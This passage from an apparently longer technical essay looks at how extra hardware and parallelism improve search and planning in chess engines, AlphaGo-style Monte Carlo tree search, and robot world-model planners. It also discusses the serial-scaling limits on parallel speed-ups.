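The other part comes from the shape of the tree. Suppose each extra ply multiplies the work by *b*, so that a search to depth *d* costs about *b*^*d*. A machine that does *k* times the work can go *x* plies deeper, where *b*^(*d*+*x*) = *k* × *b*^*d*. The *b*^*d* cancels, and

*x* = log *k* / log *b*

With 35 moves per position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta's work grows by a factor of √35, about 5.9, for each extra ply. Doubling the work therefore adds 0.39 of a ply, and a thousandfold increase adds 3.9. Parallel overhead reduces the depth surprisingly little. A thousand processors running at 50% efficiency would do 500 times the useful work and add 3.5 plies, less than half a ply short of what they would add at full efficiency.

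Stockfish's tree grows far more slowly than this because the program also skips or shortens lines that merely look bad, at some risk of missing something. *Useful data* defines the branching factor as the number that, raised to the power of the depth, gives the number of positions examined. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 reached depth 49 after 357 million positions, a branching factor of 1.49. Growth was slower still between depths 30 and 49, where the number of positions rose 57-fold, or by a factor of 1.24 per ply. At that rate, searching twice as many positions adds about 3.3 plies, and searching a thousand times as many adds more than 30.

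But these plies are not equivalent. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Branching Factor* notes that when a program extends some lines and cuts others short, its average line may not get one ply longer each time the nominal depth increases by one. The entry considers such figures nearly useless for comparing programs. They do show that better pruning makes added hardware more useful, since each doubling adds more depth when *b* is smaller. Depth still grows only logarithmically with hardware, and a fixed number of extra plies still multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

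Doubling the number of positions searched also adds less playing strength as the search grows. When the 2013 engine Houdini 3 played matches against itself, doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move gained 303 Elo, from 128,000 to 256,000 gained 136, and from two million to four million gained 79.

### Better software or more hardware

If extra computing brings such small returns, much of the progress in computer chess must have come from elsewhere. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, tried to measure how much. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough. hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine, had it play 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines, and converted the limits into the speeds of old computers.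 Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 Elo, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 could do 70 million. By this estimate, a home computer with the right software could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

hippke did not run the program on a real 486, and kept the memory constant, which flatters an old machine. The conversion to old processor speeds could also be off by up to 50%, but the software advantage hippke reports is a factor of 100 to 1,000, so this hardly matters.

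In 2021 hippke tried the reverse and ran an old engine on a modern computer. Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 Elo behind. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, and hippke estimated its rating on the modern machine at 2,689. Roughly 200 times as much computing power therefore gained Rebel 274 Elo, or about 36 per doubling. Hardware closed 23% of the 1,215 Elo gap between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one.

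Hardware accounted for more of the improvement over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the computing power of Stockfish 13 to play as well. A good home computer became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021, and running Stockfish 3 with eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 Elo. The two versions were 379 Elo apart on a public rating list, so hardware accounted for half of the difference. hippke concluded that no single percentage holds for all periods, because hardware has diminishing returns and software's share grows as the period gets longer.

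Readers raised several objections. One was that matches between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength. The Stockfish team's own matches found a gap of 631 Elo between versions 3 and 13 instead of 379, which would lower hardware's share from half to 30%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose questions had prompted the 2021 tests, wanted controls for memory as well as speed. Another reader asked whether the weak returns at high speed were a property of chess or only reflected the speeds for which programmers had tuned their engines. The tuning explanation is hard to dismiss because Houdini's gains fell off later than Stockfish 8's.

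The most serious difficulty is that software gains can depend on hardware. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which takes a lot of computing to train. John Kominek, in the discussion *The future of computer chess* (2025), noted that the Stockfish team develops its program on what amounts to a supercomputer cluster, and that nobody can fully separate the causes. hippke's tests count the gains from all that computing as software gains. They measure how much a finished program gains from a faster machine, but are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have written the program without fast machines.

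Even so, the finished programs differ greatly. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and *Useful data* gives a factor of 16 for one-minute games. The second figure is presumably an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the data is eightfold and Stockfish 17 was still ahead. Jouni Uski ran a match between a development version of Stockfish on one thread and Stockfish 8 on 64 threads, at an hour for 60 moves. The development version was leading 12–0 when Uski posted the score in *Young test shows AMAZING Stockfish progress*.

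## AlphaGo and later programs: parallel Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta pruning works well in chess, but it had little success in Go, which is played on a 19-by-19 board. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that was the first to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a search tree one path at a time and uses the results so far to decide which path to try next. This makes good use of each evaluation, but it means that each path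 depends on the ones before it.

### The four steps of MCTS

Before each move, the program repeats a short cycle, called a simulation, thousands of times:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the present position, the program follows moves down the tree it has built so far until it reaches a position at the edge, called a leaf.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new position to the tree there.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates who is winning in the new position.
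4. *Backpropagation.* It carries this estimate back up the path and updates a visit count and an average result for every move along it.

AlphaGo used neural networks in two of these steps. Its policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, gave each legal move a prior probability and predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time. Its value network estimated the winner directly from the position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the outcome of a rollout, a quick simulated game from the leaf to the end. Training could replace much of the search, since even without any search, a further-trained policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

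The selection step uses a formula known as PUCT. At each position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average result of the simulations that have played *a* from *s*, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those simulations, and *N*(*s*) is the total number for all moves at *s*. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the prior probability from the policy network, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

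### Why two threads choose the same path

Suppose a position has three possible moves, every simulation ends in a win (1) or a loss (0), and *c* is 1. After nine simulations, the figures are:

| Move | Visits | Wins | *Q* | *P* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

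A serial program tries A next, and the result of this tenth simulation determines which move it tries in the eleventh. After a win, A's total rises to 1.06 and the program tries A again. After a loss, A's total falls to 0.86, B leads with 0.90, and the program switches to B.

Suppose two threads select a move at the same time. Neither has reported a result, so both compute totals of 1.05, 0.89 and 0.70, and both choose A. The figures are also the same for both at every position below A, so they follow the same path to the same leaf. If a neural network evaluates that leaf, the second evaluation returns the same number as the first. Forty threads starting together would get one useful evaluation between them. Stockfish's threads come to search different parts of the tree because they start at different depths, but the PUCT formula has no similar way to separate threads.

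### Leaf, root and tree parallelisation

Programmers have three standard ways to divide MCTS among processors. Suppose there are four workers and each has time for 100 evaluations.

In leaf parallelisation, the program selects one leaf at a time and all four workers evaluate it. Mango used this method in the test described earlier, in which 16 threads helped only as much as 2.4 times the thinking time. Mango gained something because its evaluations were random rollouts, and the average of several is more reliable than one. Repeating an evaluation adds nothing if the network always gives the same output for a position, so the four workers would evaluate only 100 different positions, as many as one worker would alone.

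In root parallelisation, each worker builds its own tree from the current position, and the program combines the results at the end. The workers hardly need to communicate, but each repeats the others' early work, and no tree contains more than 100 evaluated positions. With PUCT and a fixed network, the four trees would be identical unless the programmer added randomness.

In tree parallelisation, all the workers share one tree, which could contain up to 400 different positions. Workers waste effort when they choose the same leaf, and they waste time when they have to wait to update the same statistics. Most strong programs combine this method with virtual loss, in which a worker records a loss for every move on its path before the evaluation has finished, then replaces that loss with the real result when it arrives.

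In the example, the first thread chooses A and immediately records a loss there. A now has three wins from five visits and a total of 0.86, so the second thread chooses B, which has 0.90. A third thread would choose A again. AlphaGo used a stronger version that counted each unfinished simulation as three losses, which would still send the second thread to B but the third to C.

Virtual loss is a guess that the first simulation will end badly. If it does, the second thread has explored the move a serial program would have tried next. If it ends in a win, a serial program would have tried A again, so the visit to B was probably less useful. The penalty can also keep threads away from a move that is clearly best, such as the only sensible way to recapture a piece.

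### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different hardware, at two seconds per move:

| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| Single machine | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 |
| Single machine | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single machine | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
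| Single machine | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The CPUs ran the search and the rollouts. The GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once) ran the neural networks. The first seven rows use the same hardware, so extra threads only put more of it to use. Going from one thread to 40 gained 687 Elo. The first two doublings added 190 and 171, and the next three added between 89 and 113 each. Virtual loss evidently worked well enough to make 40 simultaneous simulations much better than one.

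The gains from adding GPUs shrank faster than the gains from adding threads. With 40 threads, going from one GPU to two added 557 Elo, going from two to four added 112, and going from four to eight added 40. AlphaGo played slightly worse with 40 threads and one GPU than with one thread and eight GPUs. It adds positions to its tree only as fast as the GPUs can process them, so with one GPU it probably built a much smaller tree.

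In the distributed version of AlphaGo, one master machine held the whole tree and selected every path, while other machines ran the rollouts and the networks. The distributed version with 40 threads had 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version. It was rated 250 Elo higher, or about 56 Elo for each doubling of the GPUs, and won 77% of its games against the single machine. The largest distributed version had 60% more hardware than the 40-thread one and was rated 28 Elo higher.

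The results for the larger versions are imprecise. The version with 112 GPUs won 64% of its direct games against the one with 176, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 80%. The paper also gives the two main versions the same ratings, 2,890 and 3,140, at five seconds per move as at two. The team probably rated the two sets of games together, in which case the ratings do not show how much the extra three seconds helped. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell how much the gain shrank because of parallel search and how much because any extra search has diminishing value, the two causes that fastgm's Stockfish matches separated.

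### Speed-up with a fixed number of simulations

By 2010, researchers had found it surprisingly difficult to spread MCTS over several machines. Richard Segal found in *On the Scalability of Parallel UCT* (2010) that it scaled almost perfectly to at least 64 threads with virtual loss, but only to about eight without it. Much of the gain from extra threads therefore depends on keeping them from searching the same paths.

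Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, tried to spread threads out with less damage to the search than virtual loss causes. They noticed that a parallel program lacks only half of the information it needs. It can't know the result of an unfinished simulation, but it knows that the simulation has started. Their method, WU-UCT, therefore counts unfinished visits without guessing how they will turn out. It modifies UCT, an older selection formula without prior probabilities, and chooses the move with the highest value of

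*V* + *β* × √(2 ln(*N* + *O*) / (*n* + *o*))

where *V* is the move's average result and *β* sets the amount of exploration. *N* and *O* are the numbers of finished and unfinished simulations through the present position, and *n* and *o* are the same counts for the move.

Counting unfinished visits also works with PUCT. In the example with three moves, A keeps its average of 0.75 while the first thread is working, and only its exploration term falls, from 0.30 to 0.26. The second through fifth threads therefore also choose A, and the sixth chooses B. Threads that choose A can still take different paths further down the tree, because the program counts unfinished visits at every position. The adjustment has less effect on moves with more finished visits. Five unfinished visits cut the exploration term by about 18% for a move with 10 finished visits, but by only 0.25% for a move with 1,000.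 Many threads can then work below the best move at the same time, whereas virtual loss discourages this.

WU-UCT also has a master process that selects the paths and updates the tree, while workers do the slow parts, expansion and evaluation. Liu and colleagues tested it with up to 16 workers on two levels of Joy City, a mobile puzzle game, with 500 simulations for each decision. The speed-up was close to linear when they increased the workers for expansion and evaluation together. The number of workers hardly affected how many moves the program needed to pass a level. Across the different numbers of workers, the standard deviation was 0.67 moves on a level that took about 12 moves and 1.22 on one that took about 30.

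WU-UCT was then compared with leaf, root and tree parallelisation on 15 Atari games, using 16 workers and 128 simulations per decision. It had the best average score among the parallel methods in 12 games. Its lead over tree parallelisation with virtual loss was statistically significant in seven.

WU-UCT compares less well with serial search. Serial UCT took about 16 times as long and scored higher in nine of the 15 games, while WU-UCT scored higher in four and they tied in two. In eight of those nine games, WU-UCT scored between 11% and 22% less. These are averages over only ten runs, and some vary widely, but the loss does not look negligible. It is still small for a sixteenfold gain in speed. The test was also hard for parallel search, because with 128 simulations and 16 workers, each worker completes only about eight in a row.

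In both of WU-UCT's benchmarks, evaluation took far longer than selection, so one master could keep 16 workers busy. The tests don't show what would happen with hundreds of workers. If selecting a path and updating the tree took 1% as long as an evaluation, the master could keep at most about 100 workers busy.

Researchers also hold different things fixed in these tests, which explains some results that seem to conflict. Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that virtual loss made play worse with as few as four workers, while AlphaGo used it and kept improving up to 40 threads. The Atari comparison fixed the number of simulations, so poor choices of path lower the score. AlphaGo's tournament fixed the time, so a version with more threads could run more simulations, which can improve the search as a whole even if each simulation is worth less.

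### When the loss from parallel search disappears

In *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020), Liu, Liang and colleagues asked when a parallel search becomes almost as good as a serial one with the same number of simulations. If evaluation takes most of the time, almost any method gets a speed-up close to the number of workers, even if all the workers evaluate the same leaf. It is harder to maintain the quality of the search.

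They measure quality by regret. Each simulation that does not follow the best path loses some value compared with one that does, and regret is the sum of these losses. Excess regret is the regret of the parallel search minus that of the serial search. The paper proves that it can disappear in every problem, as the number of simulations grows, only if the search meets two conditions for every move in the tree:

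- The visit count used in selection must be at least the number of finished simulations plus the number of unfinished ones.
- The average result used in selection must equal, in expectation, the average that a serial search would have after that many simulations.

If a method breaks either condition anywhere, there is some decision problem in which it never catches up with serial search. The example with three moves shows why the first condition matters. Two threads chose the same path because neither count included the other thread's visit. Virtual loss breaks the second condition because it lowers A's average from 0.75 to 0.60 before there is any evidence that A is worse.

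WU-UCT meets the first condition, and was the only existing method that did, according to Liu and colleagues. None of the methods met the second. WU-UCT leaves A's average at 0.75, but that average comes from only four results. A serial search would have five, and would have used each one to choose a better path for the next. To meet the second condition, a program would have to predict what the unfinished simulations will add. The team's own method, BU-UCT, only tries to reduce the gap. It beat four other parallel methods on 11 of 15 Atari games.

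Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not guarantee that the loss disappears. For WU-UCT, the paper proves that it disappears in trees at most two levels deep. With *n* simulations and *M* workers, regret grows no faster than ln *n* + *M*/√(ln *n*), up to constant factors, and a serial search has only the first term. The second term is proportional to the number of workers and shrinks very slowly as the number of simulations grows. Going from a thousand simulations to a trillion only halves it. This is an upper bound, so actual losses may be much smaller.

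Regret may also be the wrong measure for a planner. It adds up every poor choice made during the search, but a planner that only considers a bad action loses only time, and the action it finally takes is what matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this, and point out that good choices during the search also improve the accuracy of the averages closer to the root of the tree.

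### Particle MCTS

In all these tree-parallel methods, a thread needs information about what other threads are doing before it selects a path. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by choosing paths at random. In each round of the method, PMCTS, independent searchers called particles each draw a path through the same tree. The program then evaluates all the new leaves together and updates the tree before the next round.

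At each position, a particle chooses a move with probability proportional to the move's prior probability times e^(*βq*), where *q* is the move's estimated value and *β* grows with the number of visits. Good moves are therefore more likely, but two particles can choose different moves without communicating.

Two particles will still often choose the same move. If the probabilities of three moves are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the particles will match 67% of the time. PMCTS flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling them, which gives 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 and lowers the chance of a match to 51%. Flattening makes the program try the weaker moves too often, so it corrects the results by weighting each one by the original probability divided by the flattened one. The weights for the three moves are 1.19, 0.68 and 0.47.

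Suppose each path is one move long, and two of four particles draw the first move while the other two draw one different move each. PMCTS merges the duplicates and adds their weights, giving 2.38, 0.68 and 0.47. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and calculates an effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. The result is about 2.0, so the program records the four evaluations as two visits. Recording four would overstate the reliability of the averages and lead to too little exploration afterwards.

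After the evaluation, PMCTS also reduces the weight of a path if its last move turns out to be a blunder. A player who saw the blunder would avoid it, so the blunder should not make the earlier positions on the path look worse.

Oren and colleagues compared PMCTS with two methods of tree parallelisation: virtual loss, and Virtual Means, which counts unfinished visits but leaves the averages alone, much as WU-UCT does. All the programs used the same networks and the same number of rounds and particles. They played chess and Go (on 19-by-19 and 9-by-9 boards) from 20,000 roughly balanced opening positions, and also played a smaller version of chess. PMCTS's rating rose with the number of particles, and averaged over the board games, it did at least about as well as both alternatives. On the 9-by-9 Go board, each correction to the basic method improved play. Root parallelisation gained little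 from extra processors, as the argument about identical trees predicts.

The team also tested PMCTS on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, proposed the moves in 200 small puzzles. Each decision used eight rounds and one to 32 particles, and PMCTS again scaled well compared with the alternatives. The program evaluated each leaf with eight random rollouts, so evaluating the same leaf twice still provided some new information, which makes Sokoban a milder test of the duplicate problem than chess or Go.

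These experiments compare search methods and don't show how well a top program would play. The networks were small, and the team trained its own for chess and full-sized Go. PMCTS also ran much faster than the other two methods in a timing test on 9-by-9 Go, but the test favoured it because the team wrote all three programs in a framework that runs every particle in lockstep. This forced the virtual-loss and Virtual Means versions to select their paths one after another. The team concedes that this is "not the best case for these algorithms", which normally run on threads that don't wait for one another.

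Despite these results, Oren and colleagues write that scaling MCTS with parallel hardware in a principled way "remains a major challenge". The standard selection rule needs earlier results and always makes the same choice from the same figures. A neural network also always gives the same value to the same position. Virtual loss works around both problems, but nobody can say exactly what strategy the resulting averages describe. PMCTS has a clearer theoretical basis, but its main guarantees assume that evaluation errors are independent and average out to zero. A neural network's errors aren't independent and don't average out to zero, because it tends to misjudge similar positions in the same way.

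The rounds also remain serial, and each makes the tree at most one move deeper, however many particles take part. With 128 rounds and 64 particles, PMCTS can evaluate 8,192 positions, but no line can be more than 128 moves long. A serial search of 8,192 simulations has no such limit. Few lines come near that length in practice, so it matters more that the program can revise which lines it searches only 128 times. The amount of serial computation in MCTS is therefore proportional to the number of rounds, not the number of evaluations.

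### Why GPUs favour batches

A GPU can often evaluate many positions in little more time than one, because a single position leaves most of its circuits idle and the chip fetches the network's parameters from memory only once per batch. Suppose it takes 5 milliseconds to evaluate one position and 10 to evaluate 64 together. A serial search then gets 200 evaluations per second and a batched one gets 6,400, so the batched search is better if each of its evaluations is more than 1/32 as useful as a serial one. However, each result takes twice as long to influence the next choice of what to evaluate.

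Batching saves little time if one position already uses the whole chip. A Go board has eight equivalent orientations under rotation and reflection, and Silver and colleagues tested a policy network that evaluated all eight together and averaged its outputs. One orientation took 7.1 milliseconds and eight took 55.3, so batching saved almost no time. The averaged network predicted expert moves slightly better, at 57.0% instead of 55.9%. But when it guided the search, it won 5% of games against the standard AlphaGo, while the faster version with one orientation won 55%. In its matches, AlphaGo gave each GPU one position at a time to keep the delay short.

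Ten years later, Oren and colleagues timed PMCTS with up to 128 particles on an Nvidia A100, a much more powerful GPU, and found that adding particles increased the running time only slightly. Their network for 9-by-9 Go was also small, and the board has 81 points instead of 361, so evaluating a single position probably used very little of the chip's capacity. A planner with a very large network would reach that capacity with fewer positions and gain less from evaluating them in batches.

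Batches are easiest to fill during training, when a program can search many unrelated positions at once. In a Go program that learned by playing itself, Oren and colleagues found that searching each position with four particles worked about as well as searching four times as many positions with serial search, even though it produced a quarter as many training examples. A planner with one urgent decision has only one position to search, so it can fill a batch only with paths from the same tree.

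## Robots and simulated worlds: predicting states one step after another

A Go program gets the next position from the rules almost instantly and spends most of its time judging positions. A robot has no such rules for what will happen when its gripper closes on a cup, so it needs a world model, a program or neural network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. To look 50 steps ahead, the robot usually has to run this model 50 times in a row, because each prediction starts from the one before. Extra processors can simulate more plans at once, but they can't easily make a single simulation faster.

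### How a planner tries many actions at once

Robots often plan by model predictive control. The controller looks for a good plan over a limited number of steps, carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. A robot arm can move by any distance in any direction, so its controller can't list every possible action the way a chess program can list every legal move. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes planners that draw many action sequences at random and simulate what each would lead to. No sequence depends on another, so a GPU can simulate them at the same time.

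Suppose a robot has to push a cup 10 centimetres, and a plan is a single push. The planner simulates pushes of 2, 5, 8, 13, 16 and 19 centimetres. The cross-entropy method keeps the best few, here 8 and 13. It calculates their mean (10.5) and standard deviation (2.5), then draws the next round of pushes from a bell curve with those values. After several rounds, the curve has narrowed around a good plan. A longer plan works the same way, with a mean and a standard deviation for every number in it.

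Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the plans instead of only the best few. It weights each one by e^(−cost/*λ*), where *λ* sets how strongly the best plans dominate. If the cost is the error in centimetres and *λ* is 1, the six pushes average to about 9.3 centimetres. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) ran all the simulations in parallel on a GPU and began each new search from the unused part of the previous plan. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Leveraging Parallelizable Physics Simulations* (2023) combined MPPI with a GPU physics simulator and computed hundreds of rollouts in parallel, fast enough to control real robots in real time.

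### Where extra processors stop helping

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans of 50 steps each, and its world model takes 10 milliseconds to predict one step. One processor needs 500 seconds to simulate every plan. With 1,000 processors, each simulates one plan and the search takes half a second. Using 10,000 processors would be no faster, because 9,000 of them would be idle. The work is 50,000 predictions and the span, the number of predictions that must be made one after another, is 50, so the speed-up can't exceed 50,000 / 50 = 1,000.

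When a planner refines its plan over several rounds, it must score each round before starting the next, so ten rounds take at least five seconds on any number of processors.

The idle processors could simulate 9,000 more plans in each round, but extra random plans help less as plans get longer. If each action consists of seven numbers, as is common for a robot arm, a plan of 50 actions is a point in a 350-dimensional space. If the random plans are spread evenly through that space, the distance from the best plan to the nearest sampled one is inversely proportional to the 350th root of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples reduce that distance by less than 1%.

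This is why planners refine in rounds. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) added repeated refinement to MPPI and got better control from fewer samples in simulated tasks such as driving several cars around a track. The advantage grew with the number of dimensions in each action. Rounds of refinement use samples more efficiently than one large batch, but they have to run in order.

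### How long current planners take

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model from Meta that predicts a compressed description of the next camera image. To choose each action for a robot arm, the planner ran ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, scoring 800 candidate actions per round and looking only one step ahead. Choosing each action took 16 seconds on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a GPU for desktop computers. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so each of its predictions took about 150 times as long.

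With a horizon of one step, only the ten rounds have to run one after another, so more GPUs could probably have shared most of the work done in the 16 seconds. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) connected the robot to a cluster and divided the search among several GPUs, because planning takes thousands of runs of the model. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, against about 300 million for the predictor in V-JEPA 2, and it plans several steps ahead. A plan still took several seconds, although each predicted step covers only a fifth of a second of the robot's time.

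Larger models also predict better. The 8-billion-parameter version succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object and 50% of attempts to lift one, compared with 60% and 30% for a version half its size. If better predictions require a larger network, each prediction step may take longer even with more GPUs.

Video models also work through a series of steps within each prediction. In *World Action Planner* (2026), the model starts from noise and removes it in 20 passes to produce 20 frames. Each pass takes 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia A100, so one simulated future takes about 17 seconds, and a local search over alternatives takes two to three minutes. Most of these passes may be unnecessary. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites research that cut such models to between one and four passes without much loss of quality.

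Speed is only one obstacle to planning further ahead. According to *V-JEPA 2*, prediction errors also build up along the chain, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with its length. *LeWAM* (2026) measured how success declines as the goal gets further away on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A planner using the cross-entropy method succeeded 68.7% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 12% at 50 steps and 2.7% at 100. The success rate of the paper's own planner fell from 94.7% to 43.3% over the same range.

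### Circuits, cellular automata and colliding balls

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that some problems require a long sequence of steps, however cleverly the program is written. Under the standard definition from complexity theory that it uses, a problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a reasonable number of gates (one that grows like a fixed power of the input size) and few layers (a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size). Problems with no such circuit are inherently serial. For a million inputs, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a circuit limited to its square would have at most about 400 layers.

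The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate after the gates that feed it. The problem is P-complete, which means that a program using little memory can translate any problem solvable in reasonable time into it. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for all those problems. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

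The paper then argues that predicting the world can be as hard as evaluating a circuit. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Eight rules set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no known method can, in general, skip ahead to the row's state many steps later. In a second example, from 1982, Fredkin and Toffoli described how perfectly elastic balls, bouncing off walls and one another, could act as logic gates, so anyone who could quickly predict where the balls end up could also quickly evaluate circuits.

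A problem can be "inherently serial" and still allow large speed-ups. Finding one cell of Rule 110 after 1,000 steps takes up to a million cell updates, but all the cells in a row can update at the same time. The span, or number of steps that must happen in sequence, is 1,000, so 1,000 processors could in principle make the calculation 1,000 times as fast. The definition only rules out compressing the 1,000 rows into a few dozen or so parallel layers.

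Some processes with many steps can be predicted without computing every step. In Rule 90, a simpler automaton, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. After 1,024 steps, the same rule applies to the two starting cells 1,024 places to either side, so a program can skip all the rows between.

The billiard-ball argument also applies less to robots than to idealised physics. Suppose every collision multiplies a small error in a ball's position by ten. An error of one micrometre becomes a metre after six collisions. A robot that sees the balls through a camera therefore gains nothing by simulating a hundred collisions, however fast its processors are. It does better to simulate a few and look again. The argument is stronger when the state is known exactly, as in software. A planner may have no better way to predict a program's output than to run the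 program.

### A game that forces a serial decision

The paper's theorem about decisions also covers approximately optimal choices. It concerns a game built around a circuit in which AND gates feed only OR gates and vice versa. A gate's depth is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The hard problem is finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. Kirousis and Spirakis showed in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a fixed factor is P-complete.

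The game works as follows:

1. The player sees the circuit and its inputs, next to a plain chain of *k* gates that all output 1.
2. The player picks a gate from one of the two, and the other disappears for good.
3. At each later step, the player may pick one more gate.
4. The reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked, provided that every gate picked outputs 1. Otherwise it is zero.

The chain guarantees a reward of *k*. The first move therefore comes down to whether the circuit has a 1 deeper than *k*.

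Suppose the deepest 1 in the circuit is at depth 20, and a player always earns at least half the best possible reward. The player must choose the circuit over a chain of 8, since 8 is less than half of 20, and must choose a chain of 64 over the circuit, since 20 is less than half of 64. Either choice is good enough for chains of 16 and 32. We can run copies of this player at the same time against chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The player's choice must switch somewhere between 8 and 64, which gives a rough estimate of the depth. If the player's decision rule ran fast in parallel, this procedure would be a fast parallel way to estimate a P-complete quantity. So no fast parallel decision rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward in all such games, unless every problem solvable in reasonable time can also be solved fast in parallel.

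The proof depends on the first move being irreversible. A player who could wait and take notes could use the steps of the game to evaluate the circuit layer by layer. Some real decisions also begin with an irreversible move, but many let an agent gather information before committing.

The theorem also concerns how time grows with problem size, not how long a particular decision takes. A processor that evaluates a billion gates per second, one at a time, finishes a million-gate circuit in a millisecond. Serial depth becomes a practical obstacle when each step is slow, as with a large world model, or when the chain of steps is extremely long. The paper only conjectures that inherently serial decisions are common, and it calls for more experiments to measure how serial real tasks are.

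The paper also describes three ways around its theorem. An agent may be able to tolerate rare disasters, or it can use a serial decision rule. Alternatively, a long serial learning process can find a good policy in advance and store it in a network that acts quickly.

The paper also acknowledges that its framework matters less for problems that take exponential work. Planning is often such a problem. With two options at each step, there are about 10^15 plans of 50 steps and 10^30 plans of 100. At a trillion plans per second, trying them all would take about 19 minutes for 50 steps and 40 billion years for 100, even though the chain of predictions is only twice as long.

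### Evidence from Hex and simulated bodies

As evidence for serial scaling, the paper cites experiments in which programs played the board game Hex better when MCTS added more nodes to the tree. But the number of nodes measures work, not span, because a program can add nodes one after another or in parallel batches. The Hex results do not distinguish between the two.

A better test would hold the number of nodes constant and vary how many the program adds in sequence. The WU-UCT tests came close to this, and running simulations in parallel reduced performance only slightly in the puzzle game but often lowered scores on Atari. With the number of rounds fixed instead, Particle MCTS became stronger when it ran more evaluations in parallel. Serial depth matters in tree search, but at least part of the gain from more nodes comes from work that can run in parallel.

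The paper's second experiment does separate the effects of depth and width. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, networks with eight layers of 256 units outperformed networks with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wide networks had roughly 128 times as many connections between their hidden layers. Depth clearly helped, but it may have improved training rather than provided useful extra serial steps when the network chose an action. Four extra small layers also add very little time.

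### Predicting several steps in one pass

Training a network to predict several future states at once can shorten the chain of predictions. The world model LeWorldModel predicts five steps of a plan by feeding each prediction back into itself. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) trained a network to predict the state after the first action, the first two actions, the first three and so on, each directly from the current observation and those actions. A single pass produces all five predictions.

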